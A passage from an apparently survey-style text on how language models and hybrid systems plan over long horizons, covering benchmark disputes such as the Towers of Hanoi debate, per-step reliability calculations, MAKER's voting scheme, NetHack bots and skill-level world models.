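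The model wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Language models also need far more hardware than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core and solve some tasks in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding a shortest plan.

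None of this shows that the model searches. In the Blocks World, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch, much as Blockhead does. Both Gemini and GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do particularly well in domains like this, where the same pattern of actions repeats.

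GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan in the study, with 1,729 steps, in Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors. Serving passengers one at a time takes at most four actions each, so even the largest task, with 470 passengers, needs no more than 1,880 actions. A model can produce a plan of this length by repeating one short routine.

Gemini did worse than the planners in domains where simple routines are harder to find. It solved 15 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for the best planner. In Rovers, where several vehicles on another planet have to collect samples and send back data, it solved 16 tasks, compared with 34 for the best planner. But Gemini solved only 36 of the Miconic tasks, while every planner solved all 45. Since a simple routine is enough for Miconic, its failures there probably came from carrying out very long plans.

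### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

A dispute in 2025 centred on the same ambiguity between finding a plan and carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and gradually made the puzzles larger. In the Towers of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight discs and solved nothing soon after that. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more.

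In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, several actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three actor-agent pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few large River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rarer on the web.

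When the prompt contained a method for solving the Towers of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same number of discs as they did without it. This surprised Shojaee and colleagues, who had expected following a method to take much less computation than finding one.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, raised three objections:

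- **Output length.** A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve discs therefore need about 41,000 tokens, thirteen about 82,000 and fourteen about 164,000. With the output limits that Lawsen considered, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens, a model can't write out the full solution beyond 12 or 13 discs. Some models also stopped early and said that they wanted to avoid a long answer.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution. The original study counted these puzzles as failures.
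- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models usually got it right in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for a precise success rate.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They replied that output length couldn't explain the remaining failures. With eight discs, for example, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before the model reached its output limit. The models had also failed solvable River Crossing puzzles.

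This reply answers the objection about length for puzzles of moderate size. Lawsen's program test is less informative than it looks, because the recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example that a model can recall without finding a plan, and the computer that runs the program carries out the moves. The test does show that a model can produce a correct general method and still fail to carry it out step by step.

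*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. The model still had trouble at around eight discs. Two copies working together began having trouble at four discs. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so a long plan isn't always a hard one. With four seats, one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. Every actor is always with their own agent, and moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings. With three seats, two pairs don't fit in the boat together, so the solver has to split pairs up and check who remains on each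 bank.

### Reliability over many steps

Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long plan likely to fail. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the attempt. The chance of completing *s* steps is then *p*ˢ. Setting *p*ˢ to 0.5 gives *s* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*, the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing.

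| Reliability per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete plans ten times as long, although the gain looks small on a test of single steps. A 50% chance of making all 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake requires an error rate of about one in 1.5 million. Meyerson and colleagues reached that rate by combining many model calls.

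The formula doesn't fit the Hanoi results exactly. If half the attempts at the eight-disc puzzle failed by move 40, the reliability per move would be about 0.983. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle only 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. The model also made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve. Its reliability per move therefore seems to depend on the size of the puzzle.

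Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated execution from planning by giving models both the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models could carry out more steps but were still affected by their earlier mistakes, while reasoning models largely were not. A failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't find the plan.

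The formula also assumes that nobody corrects errors. If a checker finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, a model with a reliability of 0.99 can go almost as long without an uncorrected error as an unchecked model with a reliability of 0.999. Feedback from the environment can have the same effect, but most of the puzzle tests provide no feedback and require the whole plan at once.

### Sokoban corridors

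*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other, and one box between them. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long, and each appears in four orientations. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B had to write out all the moves without seeing the board change.

All three models did well on short corridors, did worse beyond about 25 to 30 moves, and failed almost completely on the longest ones. They often got stuck repeating the same action or piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens. Sometimes their moves took the player through the box and onto the target. Unlike in the Hanoi study, the models' outputs didn't get shorter when the puzzles became too hard.

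Monti and colleagues interpret the decline as a limit on forward planning, but they also trace most of the errors to counting. Counting fits the task better as an explanation, because a corridor offers no choice of route. A player who saw the board after every move would need only the rule "move towards the target". To write the whole solution in advance, a model has to count the squares and produce the right number of identical moves. If it has a small chance of losing count at each square, its success rate falls with the corridor's length as in the formula above.

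The experiment with planning tools supports this reading. GPT-5-mini wrote a PDDL task file for each corridor, and a classical planner solved it. Accuracy then declined more smoothly with length, but the improvement was modest. Only seven of the 320 runs produced a file with syntax errors. In many other failures, the file was valid but described the corridor wrongly, so the planner solved the wrong problem and its solution stopped short of the target.

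Corrêa and colleagues' results show that 25 to 30 moves isn't a general limit for language models. Several of the models they tested produced valid plans of more than 200 steps in other domains. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of the 45 full Sokoban tasks, which had between 1 and 78 boxes. But a PDDL file lists the objects by name, so a model doesn't have to count a row of identical characters. The newer models might therefore still miscount long corridors, even though they can solve harder puzzles in another format.

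### The argument against choosing step by step

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, offer a different explanation for failures on long tasks. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which gives every available action a score for how good it looks now and takes the one with the highest score. They prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly, using a tree with two branches. With made-up numbers, it looks like this:

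| First action | Score at the start | Reward for this action | Reward on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |

The greedy policy takes A and ends with nothing, although B leads to a reward of 100. That reward could be any size, so there is no limit to how much the policy can lose.

Beam search, which keeps several partial plans at once, doesn't solve the problem if the same scores decide which plans to keep. Suppose it keeps the best eight plans, and the tree has nine actions like A that all score higher than B. The search drops B before reaching the reward. A policy that looks one step beyond each action would find the reward and choose B.

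A policy that looks ahead a fixed distance has a similar weakness. Suppose a task has *H* steps and the policy considers only the rewards of the next *k* steps. If every important reward comes one step beyond that range, the policy can miss (*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of them, rounded down. In a task with 31 steps, a policy that looks two steps ahead can miss ten important rewards.

The proofs assume that the scores needn't carry information about the future. If B's score reflected the reward it leads to, the greedy policy would choose correctly. The numbers on the clerks' boards are scores of this kind, and Leela's network plays strong chess by choosing the move with the best evaluation. So the result shows that no fixed set of local scores is safe in every environment, but it doesn't show that good long-term behaviour requires searching when choosing each action.

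It's also doubtful whether the greedy policy describes current reasoning models. Shojaee and colleagues found that on puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried several wrong solutions in its reasoning before it reached the right one. The model therefore generated alternatives and rejected some of them, at least in writing. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it arrives at its answer, so this is weaker evidence of search than an intervention on its internal activity would be.

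Wang and colleagues built FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation) to let later results influence early choices. It works much like the tree search in AlphaGo Zero, but a language model suggests a few actions for each state and scores simulated continuations of up to three steps. The model compares whole continuations, and each one's score counts towards the average of every action in it. FLARE carries out whichever first action has the best average, then searches again from the new state.

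Wang and colleagues mainly tested FLARE on questions that require following links in a database of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for instance, an agent goes from the film to the director and then to the director's birthplace. A link that looks relevant but leads away from the answer is a trap. The table compares FLARE with simpler methods. Its three accuracy columns cover different sets of questions, and each accuracy figure is an average over four language models and two agent programs.

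| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short look-ahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues chose the first action themselves. The methods did equally well when that action was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. This supports the claim that early mistakes cause much of the difference between the methods.

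However, the horizons in these experiments are short. Questions in WebQSP take one or two links, and those in CWQ usually take two to four. The database extract always contained a path to the answer. The language models came from the LLaMA and GPT-4o families, which, unlike the reasoning models in the PDDL tests, weren't trained to write long chains of thought.

The advantage of search was less clear in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A standard, untrained agent that reasons before each action succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and FLARE, which uses explicit search, succeeded in 77.8%. But a policy trained by trial and error to think before acting reached 77.4% without an explicit search tree. Wang and colleagues attribute partial look-ahead to this policy.

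### What a long task horizon measures

Outside these puzzles, language models now complete tasks that take people many hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also described the figures it published in June for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

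*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes a time horizon in hours from the number of dependent steps in a task. Neither measure shows how hard the plan is to find. Sixteen hours of work might consist of a hundred small repairs to a program, each of which the model can test and correct before starting the next, or it might depend on one early design decision that is hard to reverse. A model could do the first kind of work with good routines and a way to notice errors, while the second kind is more likely to require comparing alternatives.

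The software around the model also affects the result. Chen and colleagues call it the harness, and it may include tools, an external memory and a procedure for retrying failed steps. They consider it an open question how much of the ability to complete long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

The harness can have a large effect on a model's score, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored less than 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published in September, reports much higher scores. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing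 the model's context.

Both scores are strong evidence that the system copes with unfamiliar situations, but they don't show whether it searched for a plan or improved a single plan as it learned the rules. To find out, researchers would have to look for competing plans in the model's activity or in the harness's records, as they did in the Sokoban network.

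## Systems assembled from many simple parts

People who build a system from separate parts know what each part is for, and can remove one to see what the system can no longer do. This makes it easier to find out which part does the planning than it is with a single trained network. In some systems no part plans, because a person made the plan beforehand.

### A hand-written program for NetHack

NetHack is a computer game from the 1980s in which the player goes down through about 50 dungeon levels, fetches an amulet and brings it back up. Every game has a new dungeon, death is permanent, and winning can take hundreds of thousands of steps. In 2021, entrants in a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, wrote or trained programs to play it. Hand-written programs took the first three places (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*).

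The winner, AutoAscend, keeps a record of the game, including the layout of levels the character has left, the monsters nearby and the contents of the character's bag. It acts through strategies, which are routines for jobs such as fighting, eating or exploring a level. According to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), a central controller switches between strategies by checking conditions the programmers attached to each one. Urgent strategies can interrupt less urgent ones. If a monster appears while the character is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over, and if the character is badly hurt, the healing strategy interrupts the fighting.

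Many of the strategies are collections of cheap local rules. In a fight, the program has 34 options. The character can move, hit, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write a word on the floor that frightens weaker monsters. A fixed formula gives each option a score, and the program takes the highest. For food, the programmers settled on three rules:

- Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until the character is full.
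- If there are none, eat rations from the bag once the character is hungry.
- If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer.

A few of AutoAscend's routines look ahead within a narrow task, such as simulating how a wand's ray would bounce. But the program doesn't compare plans for the whole game. Its programmers chose the overall plan, which *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes as keeping the character on the first dungeon level until it reaches experience level 8 and then descending quickly.

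AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural-network category. For most characters, the NetHack community counts anything under 2,000 as a beginner's score. No entry came close to winning, and people who win the game score 6.98 million on average, about 1,300 times AutoAscend's median. The program did best with strong starting characters. With the Valkyrie, about one game in 20 passed 30,000 points, and a similar share reached dungeon level 10, though usually not in the same games.

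The best "neural" entry, RAPH, was itself mostly a rule program. A trained network took control when a monster came near, and otherwise the program used the first hand-written skill that applied. The team trained the network only on the parts of games in which a hostile monster was in view, joined together, so it never had to learn what to do between fights. The network therefore handled the short-term decisions, and people had designed everything with a longer horizon. Kakao Brain's team trained its networks entirely by trial and error, with 10 billion steps for each policy, and finished behind RAPH.

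Hambro and colleagues explain the gap mainly by how easily each kind of program can use human knowledge. A programmer who knows that the dungeon contains a useful town can write a strategy called "Find Minetown". A network that learns from rewards has to discover that looking for the town is worthwhile, even though the benefit may come thousands of steps later. The competition therefore shows that separate routines make it easy to encode a plan someone already has, but it is weaker evidence about whether rules or networks are better at finding plans.

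A program can also win a long game by using a shortcut. *LuckyMera* (2023) reports that BotHack, an earlier rule-based program, won NetHack, but mostly through an exploit in an old version that players can no longer use.

Points are a poor measure of progress towards winning, and several teams in 2021 raised their scores by keeping characters near the surface or ending games early. More recent work with language models also uses another measure. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language agents that use skills written as code, reports progress on a scale from BALROG, a collection of game tests for language models. The scale uses records of human games to convert the dungeon level and experience level a player has reached into the probability that a person who got that far went on to win. It runs from 0% for a character at level 1 on both counts to 100% for a character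 that wins. An agent can't raise this figure just by collecting points in safety.

### A million moves by vote

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues presented MAKER, a system that uses a small language model for every move of the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It works like this:

1. A program sends the model the current position, the previous move and instructions for choosing the next one. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
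2. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong form, for instance because a disc is missing from the new position. It then asks again.
3. It collects replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning move and position to the next call, which sees nothing of the earlier history.

A short calculation shows how much the voting helps. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, and errors are independent. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has *w* wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*w*+*k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*.

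Now swap every vote in that order. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability is (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*) × *p*^*w*. Dividing one by the other gives (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *w* is. Every order in which the right answer wins has such a mirror image, so the right answer is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them must eventually win, which gives

chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

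For the whole run, this number has to be multiplied by itself once for every move. The results for a model that is right 99% of the time are:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Wrong steps expected in the run | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

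Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three takes about a third more replies and raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. Each additional vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If wrong replies are spread over several answers, each wrong answer gets fewer votes, and the right one wins more often than the formula predicts. But voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three lowers its success rate to 23%.

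Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, aiming for at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. According to the formula, this requires an error rate below about one in 275. They found an error rate on the order of one in 1,000 among short replies. The run needed at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total.

They chose gpt-4.1-mini because they expected it to finish the job for thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered, although OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors and gpt-4.1-nano was cheaper per token. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less dependable.

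Splitting the task into single moves matters as much as the voting. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model that is right 99% of the time per move would get them all right in only about one of 23,000 attempts, so correct answers would hardly ever get enough votes. Short calls also keep the model from reading its own earlier mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues added discs, the error rate per move stayed about the same, unlike that of single models.

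The errors weren't fully independent. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The program lists each pile from bottom to top, and several replies treated the bottom disc of one pile, disc 14, as the top disc. They therefore put disc 13 on that pile, although its top disc was disc 2. These replies described the resulting pile in different ways, so their votes split among different answers.

If most replies had contained the same mistake in the same form, voting would have selected it. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a single step on which the model is usually wrong can make the whole run fail. Meyerson and colleagues found that long or badly formed replies often came from steps where the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

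The instructions in every call contained the alternating rule for the smallest disc, so the model never had to find a plan. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article by the laboratory that developed the system, refers to "flawless execution of a known plan". Voting selects among replies to the same question and isn't a form of search, because nothing in the system predicts where different moves would lead. If the puzzle began with a disc out of place, the rule could fail even if the votes were unanimous.

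An ordinary program of a few lines can also follow the rule without errors. MAKER is useful for steps that need a language model, such as reading a document or judging a request. It requires replies that the program can compare and steps small enough for the model to get right more often than not.

### Evaluation heuristics written by a language model

A language model can also write part of a search system. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write heuristics for greedy best-first search, which keeps a list of the states it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest heuristic estimate.

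For each planning domain, the model received the possible actions, two example tasks, sample heuristics for two other domains and some of the planner's code. It then wrote a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal. The researchers requested 25 functions per domain, tried each on up to 99 training tasks with five minutes per task, and kept the one that solved the most. This function then guided the search on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger. The largest Blocks World task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test, and the largest Sokoban task had 4 boxes in training and 79 in the test.

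The table compares three ways of guiding the same search, with 30 minutes for each task. The blind version has no useful estimate of the distance to the goal. The standard heuristic, h^FF, works for any domain and estimates that distance by solving a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything. The last column uses the functions written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | Blind | h^FF | DeepSeek-R1's functions |
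|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 6 | 24 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 17 | 22 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Miconic | 30 | 74 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 28 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 59 |
| All 720 | 120 | 243 | 373 |

The 200 functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote cost about $6 in total. Functions from three other models also solved more tasks in total than h^FF, with 283 to 305. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 produced functions that solved only 214, and almost two thirds of its functions crashed on every training task. Corrêa and colleagues ran these comparisons in a slow planner written in Python, but they report that their method also outperforms h^FF in Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++.

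Here the search does the planning and accepts only plans that work under the domain's rules, so a bad estimate can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan. The system therefore tolerates faulty parts far better than MAKER, where one wrong move that wins its vote can ruin the run.

Most of the 130 additional tasks were in Blocks World, Spanner and Transport, domains with a simple routine. In Spanner, the agent can't walk back, so leaving behind a spanner it will need makes the task unsolvable. A function written for this domain can count the spanners still within reach and steer the search away from dead ends. The written functions did no better than the standard heuristic in Sokoban, where boxes obstruct one another, and did worse in Floortile. The gains were thus largest where an agent can deal with subgoals almost one at a time, which fits the pattern of width.

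The language model could also have written the plans itself. In the researchers' later test, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of the tasks this way, compared with 52% when functions it wrote guided a search. The tasks were different, so the gap may not be meaningful. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the later tasks without a search program, a higher share than the weaker DeepSeek-R1 solved with one. But a model that writes whole plans has to reason at length about every task, while the function that guides a search is written once for the whole domain.

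### Planning with whole skills

A robot arm needs hundreds of small motor commands to move a single block, so a search over commands has a very long horizon. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) shortens the horizon by making each step of the search a complete skill, such as putting one block on another. The paper's simulated robot arm rearranges six blocks on a table with 12 marked regions.

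The system has three main parts. A trained policy turns the choice of a skill into 256 motor commands. A trained world model predicts how the scene will look after the whole skill. A beam search uses these predictions to build sequences of skills. At each length, it keeps the 32 sequences whose predicted scenes are closest to the goal. The robot carries out the first skill of the best sequence, looks at the table and plans again.

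The test included 100 tasks for each minimum number of skills from 1 to 14, and the robot had five more turns than the minimum. When the search chose among labels that name a skill, a block and a target, the robot solved 93% to 96% of tasks that needed up to six skills. A comparison system that used the same kind of world model to plan individual commands solved 1% of the tasks that needed one skill and none of the others. It needed 38 predictions to cover one skill, so a task with 14 skills would have needed more than 500.

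To see what the predictions contributed, the researchers removed the world model and had the robot carry out a random valid skill at every turn. The robot could still move blocks competently, but it solved none of the tasks, even those that needed only one skill. It therefore needs a way to choose actions that lead towards the goal, in addition to competent parts and a list of permitted actions.

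This ablation, or removal of a component, doesn't show that skills have to be chosen by search. The beam search needs scores to rank sequences, so removing the scores also removed the search. The alternative tested was also the weakest possible one. The experiment didn't include a trained policy or a set of rules like Blockhead's, either of which might choose skills sensibly without predicting their results, although the limit of five extra turns would penalise a routine that clears the whole table first.

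Another ablation removed the hand-written rules that limit the search to skills possible in each state, such as the rule that the robot can't move a block with another on top. The search then considered every combination of a skill with an existing block and target, and the success rate with the labels fell by 10 to 47 percentage points. Much of the system's performance therefore depended on human knowledge of valid actions, even though a search compared the plans.

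### Who supplies the decomposition

Each of these systems depends on someone having divided the task into suitable pieces:

| System | Who defined the pieces | What compares possible futures |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | programmers who knew the game | a few routines, within single jobs |
| MAKER on Hanoi | researchers, through the prompt and program | nothing |
| Search with model-written heuristics | people who described each domain's actions | greedy best-first search |
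| Skill-level world model | researchers, who divided demonstrations into skills | beam search |

Matoses Gimenez and colleagues tried to reduce the human input. In one version, the system learned its own code for each skill by comparing the scenes before and after it. The code recorded which block moved and where. This version solved 92% of the single-skill tasks, about as many as the version with labels. On tasks with two to five skills, its success rate was half to three quarters that of the labeled version. The demonstrations were still divided into complete skills, so the system didn't have to learn where one skill ended and the next began.

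In a preliminary experiment with multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues also had a language model decide how to break up the problem. Some model calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers, and other calls vote on the proposals. The system then solves each part or splits it again. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly every time and pairs of six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time. So a language model can sometimes supply the decomposition, but multiplication is a favourable case because textbooks explain how to split it and the partial products can be worked out separately. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems for which nobody could find a suitable decomposition in a reasonable time.

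### When subgoals interact

Dividing a task saves the most work when the pieces are independent. Suppose a task has ten subgoals and five ways of achieving each. If the choices don't affect one another, a planner can examine 50 options and take the best for each subgoal. If any choice can spoil any other, the planner may have to consider 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations.

In NetHack, characters who stay near the surface meet fewer dangerous monsters, but they run out of food if they don't explore. Hambro and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the many deaths from hunger in the competition. About a third of the games played by AutoAscend, the winning program, ended when the character had already fainted from hunger. Its rule of staying on the first level until the character is strong probably adds to the problem.

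The controller can't resolve such a conflict by switching to the most urgent strategy, because by the time hunger is urgent, there may be no food within reach. Programmers could add a rule for leaving the level earlier, but 20 strategies form 190 pairs, and any pair might need its own rule. A program that predicted the consequences of staying could weigh food against safety without a special rule for every conflict, if it predicted far enough ahead.

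The robot does make such predictions, but it still has trouble when subgoals interact. If two blocks have to swap places, the robot must first put one of them somewhere else, which leaves both in the wrong place. A sequence that starts by putting an unrelated block where it belongs looks closer to the goal. If enough such sequences are available, the beam search drops the one that starts the swap.

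Matoses Gimenez and colleagues found that success fell once tasks needed seven skills or more, and was near zero beyond 12. For a task that needed 14, the world model gave an optimal plan an error score of 7 to 20, compared with about 300 for random sequences. These scores would have identified a good plan, but the search usually discarded it before it was complete. Keeping 256 sequences instead of 32 didn't help. The exception was a 14-skill task in which the robot had to swap two towers. It succeeded in 87% of trials because the preparatory moves in that layout began to reduce the predicted distance early enough for the search to keep the plan.

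Search therefore still depends on a good evaluation heuristic, which here is distance from the goal. Proposed improvements include better ways of suggesting actions and scores that account for necessary detours.

Voting can't supply what such a heuristic lacks. In the guest-list problem, a MAKER-like system could use one call per guest to decide whether to send an invitation. Each call would be short and its answer easy to compare with others, but the right answer depends on all the other guests. A call given information about only one guest can't determine that answer, and more votes would only make the system's guess more consistent.
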